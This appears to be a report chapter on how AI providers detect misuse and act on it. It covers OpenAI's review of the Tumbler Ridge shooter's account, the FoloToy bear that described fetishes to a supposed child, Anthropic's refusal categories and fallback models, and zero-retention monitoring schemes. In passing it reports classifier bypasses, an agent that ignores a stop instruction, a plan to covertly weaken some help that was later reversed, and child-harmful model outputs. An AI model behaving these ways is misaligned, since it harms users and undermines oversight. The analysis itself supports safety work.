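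OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that it required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before referring an account to police. According to O'Leary, the reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning. Some of them may have disagreed. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had debated going to the police, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen people reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson, the law firm representing the Raines in their suit against OpenAI, was summarizing press reports. OpenAI has confirmed only that it considered a referral.

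The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who open new accounts missed a second account, which the company found only after the police had published the attacker's name. OpenAI then gave that account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who confirmed to the Vancouver Sun that the company had contacted them after the shooting. The provincial government told 1130 NewsRadio that OpenAI had not mentioned its concerns about the account at a prearranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack.

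The requirement that a risk be imminent probably mattered more than any individual reviewer's mistake. Imminence is a sensible test for sending an ambulance or a patrol car, but it works poorly for someone who may attack in eight months, because a reviewer who correctly judges that nothing is about to happen will close the case. After a ban, the company also can no longer monitor the person, at least until it recognizes a new account.

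OpenAI has since changed how it applies the test. Its April 2026 policy, *Our commitment to community safety*, still refers to "an imminent and credible risk", but reviewers no longer need the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases, and the most worrying ones get a longer investigation against structured criteria. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

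According to the letter, OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months ago", which means before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention anyone reviewing the accounts OpenAI had banned under the older criteria. If someone had, the company might have referred this account in time.

It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack, because that depends on what the police would have done with a report of violent conversations and no stated plan. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without that history, outsiders had difficulty judging the reviewers' decision.

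In December 2026, documents filed in lawsuits against OpenAI described some of the conversations. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) summarizes one 90-page suit. If the reviewers were looking at stories like these in June 2025, they had a difficult task, because many people write violent fiction and almost none of them attack anyone.

### The FoloToy bear

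FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that talked to children using a choice of language models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested the bear and published its findings on November 13, 2025. With simple but persistent prompting, the bear explained sexual fetishes in detail and asked the user, supposedly a child, which would be the most fun to explore. On November 14, PIRG said that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025).

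OpenAI appears to have learned of the problem from PIRG. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) places the suspension after PIRG's report, and no earlier warning from OpenAI to FoloToy has become public. OpenAI could still have sent one, since providers send such warnings privately. But 80 Level's *AI powered teddy bear found telling children about fetishes* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it monitors every developer who uses its API to make sure its services don't harm minors. OpenAI was defending its monitoring, so it would have had good reason to mention an earlier detection.

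That monitoring could plausibly have missed the bear. The same words might be acceptable in an application for adults, so a classifier would have needed to know that the listener was a child. FoloToy knew this, but OpenAI could have learned it only from FoloToy's instructions to the model or from the conversations. OpenAI also couldn't see everything the bear said. Kumma's advice on where to find knives, pills and matches came from tests with a model from another provider, Mistral, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. FoloToy was therefore best placed to find both problems, and it could have run the same tests as PIRG before selling the toy.

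FoloToy suspended sales and announced a safety audit of all its products. It resumed sales before the end of November, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review".

Reporters found conflicting evidence about which model the bear then used. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* quoted a statement on FoloToy's website that its toys ran on GPT-4o. Landymore found OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models among the options on the portal where customers choose the bear's model. But AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that the bear had returned without OpenAI, and that the website then named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had restored access.

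The website may have changed between visits. If AFP's version was correct even for a few days, FoloToy got around the suspension by changing supplier. OpenAI can withdraw its own model from a toy, but it can't take the toy off the market or set what the next provider's classifier detects.

### Which part of the warning failed

A warning can fail because of what the system detects, who receives the warning, how much information it contains, when it arrives or what the recipient can do about it.

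| | Raine (partly alleged) | Tumbler Ridge | FoloToy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Caught many messages, missed the last photograph | Caught the first account, missed the second | None known before PIRG's tests |
| Recipient | No person, as far as the complaint shows | OpenAI's reviewers, but not the police | OpenAI, through PIRG's findings |
| Content | Separate scores for each message | Enough for a ban; the parties dispute whether it justified a referral | Detailed examples from the tests |
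| Timing | Months before the death | About eight months before the attack | After the toy was on sale |
| Power to act | OpenAI could decline requests or have a person review the chats | OpenAI could ban the account and call the police | OpenAI could cut off its own models only |

In both ChatGPT cases, the main failure was in who received the warning. If the complaint is right, nobody received the flags about Adam Raine. At Tumbler Ridge, the warning reached people who understood it and had the authority to pass it on, but they kept it inside the company, as their rules required. Only one firm was involved in each case, so neither failure can be blamed on a missing channel between firms. A faster or more detailed alert would have achieved little without someone whose job was to act on it.

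The bear case was a failure of detection. OpenAI had a way to reach FoloToy and used its strongest measure within about a day of PIRG's report, but by then children already had the toy. Better alerts from provider to operator would help in a case like this only if the provider noticed the harm first.

### Police, parents and trusted contacts

Reporting every flagged ChatGPT user to the police could produce too many mistaken reports for them to handle, even though every ignored flag looks like a missed chance after a death. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If OpenAI wrongly reported just one user in 100,000 each week (an invented rate), the police would receive more than 9,000 mistaken reports a week. Officers who followed up on them all with visits would have less time for the accurate ones, and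 would probably start to ignore OpenAI's reports.

A mistaken report to the police can also do harm. OpenAI has argued that a young person may be distressed when officers arrive unannounced. The report also has to reach the right police force, and heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked whether that would be the force where the user lives or where OpenAI has its headquarters. Reporting to the user's local force requires OpenAI to know where the user is.

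Alerting the police also raises a privacy problem. People tell ChatGPT things that they haven't told anyone else, partly because they expect no consequences. If they come to expect it to call the police, some will stop mentioning suicide, and ChatGPT won't know to suggest a hotline. This effect is hard to measure, because people who keep quiet leave no record. The argument for alerting the police is that many lives may be at risk. Altman estimated in September 2025 that as many as 1,500 people a week might be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*.

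These are good arguments against automatic referral to the police, but much weaker ones against having a trained person read the worst conversations. In Adam Raine's case, someone could have read the 23 messages that scored above 90% without telling anyone outside OpenAI. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI employees had already read the attacker's conversations, so most of the loss of privacy had happened before they decided whether to call the police.

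For self-harm, OpenAI has mostly turned to people closer to the user, starting with alerts to parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says the teenager must agree to the link, and that OpenAI shares only what parents or emergency responders need to keep the teenager safe. Altman called it "very reasonable" to alert the authorities when a suicidal minor's parents can't be reached, but said the change was not yet final.

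Adults got a similar option, Trusted Contact, in May 2026. It lets a user name a friend or relative in advance. According to *OpenAI introduces new 'Trusted Contact' safeguard for cases of possible self-harm*, if a conversation turns to self-harm, ChatGPT encourages the user to contact the friend or relative, and OpenAI sends that person an automated alert that suggests checking in.

Both features rely on the user's consent, which answers much of the privacy objection but means they protect only people who set them up. A teenager who is hiding something from his parents has a reason not to link accounts, and some teenagers are in danger from their parents. An isolated adult may have nobody to name. Neither feature would have helped at Tumbler Ridge, because they cover only harm to oneself.

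OpenAI has also tried to improve how ChatGPT responds before anyone else gets involved. In 2026 it began giving the chatbot short safety summaries, which carry warning signs from earlier messages into later ones. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries address the weakness described in the Raine complaint, that OpenAI's system scored each message separately and didn't combine the scores. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, but a mistake leads to an overcautious answer rather than a police visit.

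## Mid-2026: refusals that give a reason and can pass to another model

When a provider's classifier declines a request from an application, the operator's server receives a refusal instead of an answer. The operator can see at once which request caused it and look up which user sent it. The developers who got OpenAI's warning emails wanted this information but couldn't get it. In 2025, though, Claude's refusals still didn't include a reason.

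### From a bare refusal to a category

Starting with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic ran classifiers on answers while they streamed to the application. If a classifier found a possible violation, the stream stopped with the `stop_reason` field set to `refusal`. The operator had to write its own message for the user without knowing whether the problem was malware, a virus or a misunderstanding. It also had to remove or rewrite the refused message, or Claude would keep refusing for the rest of the conversation.

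Since Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a refusal can also include a category and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a response with HTTP status 200, the standard web code for success, and the same `refusal` in `stop_reason`. The `stop_details` field holds a category such as `cyber` and a sentence such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Operators can display the sentence but shouldn't write code that depends on it, because Anthropic changes the wording. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* has a sterner sentence for the same category, calling the content "violative".

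The table lists the five categories and the fallback model, a second model that can answer after the first model's safeguards block a request. The fallback model is taken from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| Category | What the request might do | Fallback from Fable | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Enable hacking, such as malware or exploits | Opus 4.8 | No |
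| `bio` | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Opus 5 | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help to develop competing AI models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Get the model to write out its internal reasoning | None | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Break another part of the usage policy | None listed | No |

The category and explanation can also be null (empty) when a refusal doesn't fit any named category. The response is still a refusal, and Anthropic won't fill in the category later. An application that checks only the category could wrongly treat the refusal as a clean result, so Anthropic tells operators to check `stop_reason` first.

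This format covers only refusals by classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. An operator that counts `refusal` responses will miss all the refusals that Claude writes.

### One declined request, three outcomes

Suppose the tutoring company adds a course in computer security. A student pastes in a deliberately flawed program from an exercise and asks for code that exploits the flaw. Anthropic puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use" in its published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, because security professionals do it for work and only the context separates them from criminals. The classifier doesn't have the course syllabus, so it blocks the request before Fable writes anything. The company's server receives a success code, an empty answer and the category `cyber`.

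If the company's code doesn't check `stop_reason`, the student sees a blank reply, or the application crashes when it tries to read the missing text. The company's error monitoring may show nothing wrong because the request counts as successful, so the company may not learn of the problem until someone reports that the tutor is broken. If the student tries again, they will probably get another refusal. Even a harmless question about passwords can fail if the application keeps the refused message in the conversation.

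If the application shows the refusal, the student at least knows what happened and can ask for an explanation of the flaw instead of a working attack. The company can record the refusal in the student's account and check it against the course. But a student with a legitimate exercise still has no answer, and may switch to a different tutor.

If the company has set a fallback model, the same request goes to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse too, but if it answers, the student just sees a reply. Anthropic justified this design at Fable 5's launch by arguing that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than an outright refusal. That is true for this student, but if Opus 4.8 answered, it would be equally true for someone who had enrolled to learn how to break into a hospital.

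### How a request passes to another model

Operators can set up a fallback on Anthropic's servers or in their own software. For server-side fallback, the operator adds a `fallbacks` setting to the request. The value `default` lets Anthropic choose a model according to the category of the refusal. The operator can instead name up to three models from a list Anthropic permits, and the API tries them in order. Either way, the operator sends one request and receives one response. Server-side fallback is in beta on Anthropic's own API and on one of the two versions of Claude that Google Cloud offers.

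Client-side fallback works on any cloud host. Anthropic's software library can detect the refusal and resend the request to the next model on the operator's list, or the operator can write its own code to do this. Switching models normally costs extra, because the new model can't reuse what the first one stored and has to process the whole conversation from the start. Anthropic refunds that cost through a credit. On AWS, the operator has to claim the credit within five minutes and resend the conversation unchanged.

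Either kind of fallback can fail. If the fallback model is overloaded, a server-side request returns the original refusal with the name of a model to try later. An agent may call other models while it runs a tool, and the `fallbacks` setting doesn't apply to those calls, so one part of a task can stop at a refusal while the rest continues.

The response's `model` field names the model that answered. A marker in the content shows where one model handed over to the other and why, and `usage.iterations` lists each attempt. If the refusal comes partway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text already on the screen.

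After a fallback, Anthropic keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over. Later requests in the same conversation go straight to that model if they include the `fallbacks` setting. Anthropic stores a hash of the conversation instead of its text. This avoids paying for refusals that would probably recur, but a student whose request is wrongly flagged once may get the weaker model for the rest of the lesson. These later responses have no handover marker and no category, because no classifier declined the requests.

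In Anthropic's own applications, switching models is automatic unless the user turns it off. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model. API customers have to opt in, and they decide what their users see. Anthropic advises them to set up a fallback "instead of surfacing a refusal to the user". The operator of a tutoring application can follow that advice without telling students that a weaker model is answering.

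### OpenAI's errors and additional checks

OpenAI had tried rerouting earlier in 2026. Its monitors sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the API logs showed which model had responded, but at first only a test version of the Codex command-line tool notified users of the switch.

OpenAI now uses an error called `cyber_policy` for its API models with the strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI withdraws access for seven days and further requests fail with this error. Safety identifiers can again limit the loss of access to one user instead of the whole organization. An operator that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access sooner.

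Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing them, apart from stated exceptions. For ZDR customers, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through a streamed answer. It uses the same `cyber_policy` code, so these customers can't tell from the code alone whether OpenAI has declined one request or withdrawn access altogether.

The OpenAI error is harder to overlook than a Claude refusal because ordinary error monitoring will catch it. But it can also affect an innocent user for much longer, because a withdrawal of access can last for days, while a Claude refusal affects one request, or an hour of conversation if a fallback takes over.

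OpenAI has a milder measure for GPT-5.6, much like the delayed responses it introduced with GPT-5. Codex shows the user a notice that a request needs additional safety checks, and if the answer fails them, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says the notice doesn't by itself mean that the user broke a rule. After an account sends a high volume of risky requests, the checks can temporarily apply to everything it sends to certain models, including requests unrelated to hacking or biology.

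While waiting, the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use these checks. OpenAI promises the retry option won't switch models silently. The result is similar to an Anthropic fallback, except that the user chooses to switch and so knows that something triggered a check.

Professionals can apply for fewer restrictions through OpenAI's Trusted Access program. But in managed workspaces, OpenAI limits that access to approved internal users, and a company can't extend it to its customers. A security firm can therefore get an exemption for its own staff, but the tutoring company couldn't use one to help its students.

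### How often the refusals are mistaken

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 fell back in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it puts an upper limit on the total disruption but doesn't give the false-positive rate. The average also covers all users, and someone who spends all day on biology had a very different experience from someone who writes marketing copy.

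*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark. The classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The classifier was plainly reacting to the subject of the questions rather than the danger. The test used only 15 questions per subject, and its percentages are out of date because it predates the August update to the biology classifier.

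Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so a biology student with a fallback would still have received every answer, though with some loss of quality. Without a fallback, the testers got an error from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They warned that one such error could halt a larger task involving several agents.

Other testers also found most of the refusals and fallbacks in particular subjects. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. No computer security question failed in the academic test, but that test used different questions, which required knowledge and not working code.

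Security professionals complained early. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Amazon researchers then found a way around the cyber classifier, and Anthropic trained a new one that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. Developers working in C, C++ and Rust soon reported that words in their files such as "hook" and "unsafe", an ordinary Rust keyword, could trigger it, according to it-daily's *False Positives*.

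In September, Anthropic promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, so the figure doesn't prove that the classifier had become that much more accurate. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

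An operator can't tell from any of these figures what share of its `cyber` refusals involve a real attacker. For most applications the share is probably tiny, because real attackers are rare.

### How much a refusal should explain

Anthropic initially decided not to tell users when Fable 5 gave them deliberately weaker help with building frontier AI models, according to the model's system card, a long document on its safety. The company planned to weaken the help by altering prompts or adjusting the model itself, and estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic.

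Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, made the best practical objection. He runs a small travel application and trains his own search-ranking models. If Claude gave him bad advice on that work, he couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden rule had taken effect. The damage extends well beyond the 0.03%, because anyone doing similar work now has a reason to suspect that a hidden rule caused an ordinary mistake. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage".

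Anthropic apologized and reversed the decision the day after the launch. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, it explained that visible safeguards take time to build because they must withstand probing, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. It called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason.

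The worry about probing is reasonable. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a simple hacking task, and could rewind and try again whenever a classifier blocked it. That attacker only needed to know that it had been blocked, and someone who asks for malware learns very little more from the word `cyber`. A refusal would help an attacker get through far more if it quoted the offending passage or showed how close the request came to the threshold. Anthropic's format includes neither.

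An honest operator, on the other hand, can use a refusal's category to fix its own prompt. Many applications ask a model to write its reasoning in a "scratchpad" before it answers, and Fable's classifiers may treat this as an attempt to copy the model's thinking. An operator that received no reason might blame its users or keep retrying, but if it sees the category `reasoning_extraction`, its programmers can find the instruction and delete it.

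The developer in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* had no such help. He had used Codex to build a tool that exported account records from his own company's system, and the warning arrived about a day after he finished. Someone replied in the thread that his request for clearer information was useful feedback, but gave no timeline.

A sensible middle course is to give the category of a refusal automatically and leave finer details to human support staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask customers who report a mistaken block to send the request ID, which lets staff find the exact request. Staff could then explain more to a hospital than to an account opened yesterday. This only works if they look at the request, and the false warnings of March 2025 are a reason to doubt that they will.

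Anthropic also tries to discourage probing by charging for it. A refusal before any output is free in the `cyber`, `general_harms` and null categories, but is billed at the normal rate in the other three, where Anthropic measures the fewest false positives. The charge is small for short requests. Anthropic's sample refusal used 412 tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers bill. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens, 10,000 refusals of that length would cost about $41. Probing with long conversations would cost much more. The charge doesn't deter a thief with a stolen API key, because the key's owner pays. It also applies to harmless requests that set off the classifier, such as a biology teacher's question.

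### When a fallback hides a warning

A fallback works best when the user hardly notices it, so the operator can easily miss it too. Anthropic advises operators to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert for any gap between the two. This works well for finding users who got no answer but poorly for finding misuse. If one student makes 50 requests for exploits and Opus 4.8 answers all 50, the two counts match and no alert goes off.

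The hour of automatic routing makes the operator's log harder to interpret. Suppose Fable's classifier declines a student's first request and the next 29 go straight to Opus 4.8. The log then contains one refusal and 30 fallback answers, with no category for the last 29 requests, which might be further attempts at an attack or questions about the exam timetable. Counting refusals would understate a persistent attacker's activity, while counting fallback answers would make an innocent student with one false positive look suspicious.

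Anthropic limits the harm by sending the refused request to a model that it considers less dangerous in that area, and by offering no fallback for some categories. In the chikungunya case, the reseller instead passed refused requests to a competitor's model. An operator that writes its own retry code can do the same, perhaps without intending harm, if its programmers treat a refusal like any other outage.

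But switching to a weaker model doesn't change what the user is trying to do, and only the operator is likely to know enough to find that out. The operator can't investigate every fallback. If the tutoring company had 2,000 sessions a day and 5% of them fell back to the weaker model (invented numbers), it would have 100 to read each day, nearly all of them harmless. It could instead record the category, time and user account for each refusal, and review only users with several refusals in the same category within a week.

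The reviewer would need to see the conversation as well as the refusal count. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a student can set one off by uploading a document that someone else wrote. A run of `cyber` refusals might come from a student planning an attack, a class working through the same exercise, or a web page containing hidden instructions for the model. The company would respond differently to each. If a fallback has answered every request, the students have no reason to report a problem.

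## June to December 2026: who keeps the monitoring records and who reviews the alerts

The tutoring company keeps its own records, so it can count how many of a student's requests were refused over a week. A provider that has agreed to zero data retention (ZDR) can't do this, because it doesn't keep the student's earlier requests. Many banks, hospitals and law firms insist on ZDR. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that ZDR in its existing form hid some of the most serious misuse of their strongest models. They spent the second half of the year working out who should keep the records instead.

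### Misuse that no single request reveals

Suppose someone wants a model's help to break into a hospital's network. On Monday they ask how to list the software running on a group of servers. On Tuesday they ask which known flaws affect an old file-transfer program. Later in the week they ask for a script that tries a list of passwords and a fast way to compress and move a large folder. Network administrators make the same requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports a similar example from OpenAI, in which several requests look like ordinary research until someone reads them together and recognizes an attempted cyberattack.

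Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are ten times as likely as other users to send each of these four requests. The first request raises the odds that the account belongs to an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000, which is too low for anyone to act on. The second raises them to 1 in 1,000, and the fourth to roughly 1 in 10, which is high enough to justify a person's review. A system that keeps no record of earlier requests would never get past 1 in 10,000. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence because the requests aren't independent. For example, a security tester whom the hospital has hired would send all four.

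A provider could keep its classifier's scores and discard only the text. OpenAI's definition of zero data retention (ZDR) seems to allow this, because it excludes customer content from the monitoring logs, and OpenAI describes classifier results separately, as metadata. Stored scores would let a provider combine weak evidence about one account, but without the text it couldn't go back and discover, for example, that a request about servers on Monday and one about passwords on Thursday involved the same hospital.

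Real attacks have been spread across agents and sessions in this way. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, writes that Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A check on any one of those agents would have found only that agent's small task.

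Stored records can also reveal an agent that misbehaves without any attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop. Each later action may be ordinary work, so a system can detect the problem only if it also has the instruction to stop.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's first response was to end ZDR for its strongest models. From June 9, 2026, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required anyone using Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 or later models of similar ability to accept 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs on every platform. Consumers and ordinary business customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their data. Customers with ZDR had to turn on retention for the part of their account that would use the new models, but could keep ZDR elsewhere. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the prompts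 and outputs stayed in the cloud host's environment.

Anthropic's employees could open a stored conversation only if a system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations, using software that blocked copying and downloading. Every access was recorded in a log that the reviewers couldn't alter. The stored text was deleted automatically after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

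These controls didn't solve the problem for many customers, because Anthropic's reviewers could still see the material. Anthropic later acknowledged that strict rules govern who may read privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. A company that lets another supplier store its data may also have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that storing proprietary data violates Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR claim is too broad, since the regulation covers personal data and permits storage for some purposes, but a bank's lawyers can reject a service without being certain that using it is illegal.

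On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) and complained that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content. OpenAI didn't name Anthropic, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) did. On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers would get zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

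That concession is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument for the rule. In June it argued that finding the worst misuse required stored records, but from September it offered eligible customers the same class of model without them. Anthropic had itself reported that some misuse involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and a thief using a company's credentials can do as much damage as a dishonest company. This weakens the best defense of the concession, which is that the eligible customers are mostly established companies with no wish to attack anyone.

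### How OpenAI's Private Safety Processing handles a suspicious pattern

Suppose the four requests about the hospital came from a bank's account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two ways to store the prompts and responses. In the first, the bank keeps them on infrastructure it controls. In the second, they sit on OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the bank controls. In both, OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find the pattern, the bank gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity.

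OpenAI's staff don't receive the conversations, even when one is flagged. The exception is any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

OpenAI can still act against the account, and uses the category and severity to decide whether it should. Someone at OpenAI might therefore have to decide whether to cut off a bank based on a label such as "cyberattack, severe", without reading the conversations behind it. If the bank checks its own records and disagrees, it can appeal and choose which conversations to share. Developers who received false warnings in March 2025 had to appeal without seeing any evidence. With PSP, the customer has the evidence, and OpenAI has to judge the appeal on whatever the customer sends.

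The detector has to decrypt the text before it can look for patterns, so OpenAI needs a technical way to keep its promise that nobody there can read it. It could use confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. Remote attestation adds a signed fingerprint of the program. The bank's key server can check this fingerprint and release the decryption key only to a version of the detector that the bank has approved.

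*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such tools can give customers stronger guarantees than a written policy. It also lists software updates among the difficulties, because every change to the detector changes its fingerprint. If the bank insists on approving each new version, it may be using an outdated detector against new attacks, but if it approves them all automatically, it has to trust OpenAI again.

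OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By early November its documentation listed two forms of PSP and referred customers to the white paper and a setup guide. Both forms are for business customers who have OpenAI's approval. PSP doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR.

In "ZDR with PSP", the customer must set up its own storage and meet further technical requirements. In "Private Retention with PSP", previously called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and rules out human review unless the law requires it. In the August announcement, OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys to this kind of storage. The November documentation describes the logs only as encrypted and refers readers to an appendix of the white paper for more.

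Private Retention is also less voluntary than the preview suggested. OpenAI reserves the right to declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, with written notice, and to keep that customer's content under Private Retention instead. Private Retention covers three of OpenAI's interfaces, but not live voice or image generation.

Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review, which could weaken detection. The four hospital requests look harmless separately, so a classifier might flag none of them. If OpenAI kept a random tenth of all requests (an invented share), it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping all four. Keeping every request from a random tenth of accounts would take about as much storage and give it a 1 in 10 chance of keeping all four. The documentation doesn't explain how OpenAI draws the sample.

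### How Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards handle the same pattern

With EFS, the bank's prompts and responses go into its own cloud account, for example on Amazon S3. The bank sets the encryption keys, access rules and audit logging. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the text has reached the bank's storage.

Automated systems then analyze a "rolling window" of traffic, in which old records drop out as new ones arrive. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. A window of any length can miss an attack spread over a longer period. For example, an attacker who asks one question every two months would leave at most one request in a 30-day window.

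If the system finds the hospital pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case, which the bank can collect from its storage or through an API. The bank can also send these cases to its security information and event management (SIEM) system, where a security team gathers alerts from all its software. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the bank can share it without exposing confidential text. But an analyst investigating a case has to find the conversation in the bank's storage and needs permission to read it.

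Which company runs the detector depends on how the bank buys Claude. If it buys through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud host runs the safeguards and the data stays in the host's environment. Anthropic then has even less contact with the incident than it would on its own platform.

Anthropic has said flags go directly to customers, whose "people take it from there". In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't explain whether it also receives a category and severity, as OpenAI does. This hardly matters if the customer is an honest bank, but Anthropic may need that information to detect a customer that is itself doing harm.

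Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. If a bank chose its own storage but not automated review, Anthropic's employees would presumably still read flagged conversations, so the bank's clients can't tell who can see their data just from knowing that the bank uses EFS. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud host bills for storing, reading and moving the records.

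EFS reached public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported the change on November 23, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, covered the beta the next day. Support for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's model-hosting service, was still to come. Completing the request form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page doesn't guarantee a place.

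AWS gives Amazon Bedrock customers who are eligible for EFS full ZDR only until December 31, 2026. After that, it will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection. A bank that wants the records in its own storage therefore had less than six weeks between the start of the beta and the deadline to set this up. If the bank lets AWS spread its requests across regions, AWS keeps each record in the region that processed the request, which could be a problem if the bank's data has to stay in one country.

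*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* suggests asking providers where they store customer data, how long they keep it and what they do with it. For safety alerts, customers also need to know who investigates and who can cut off access.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
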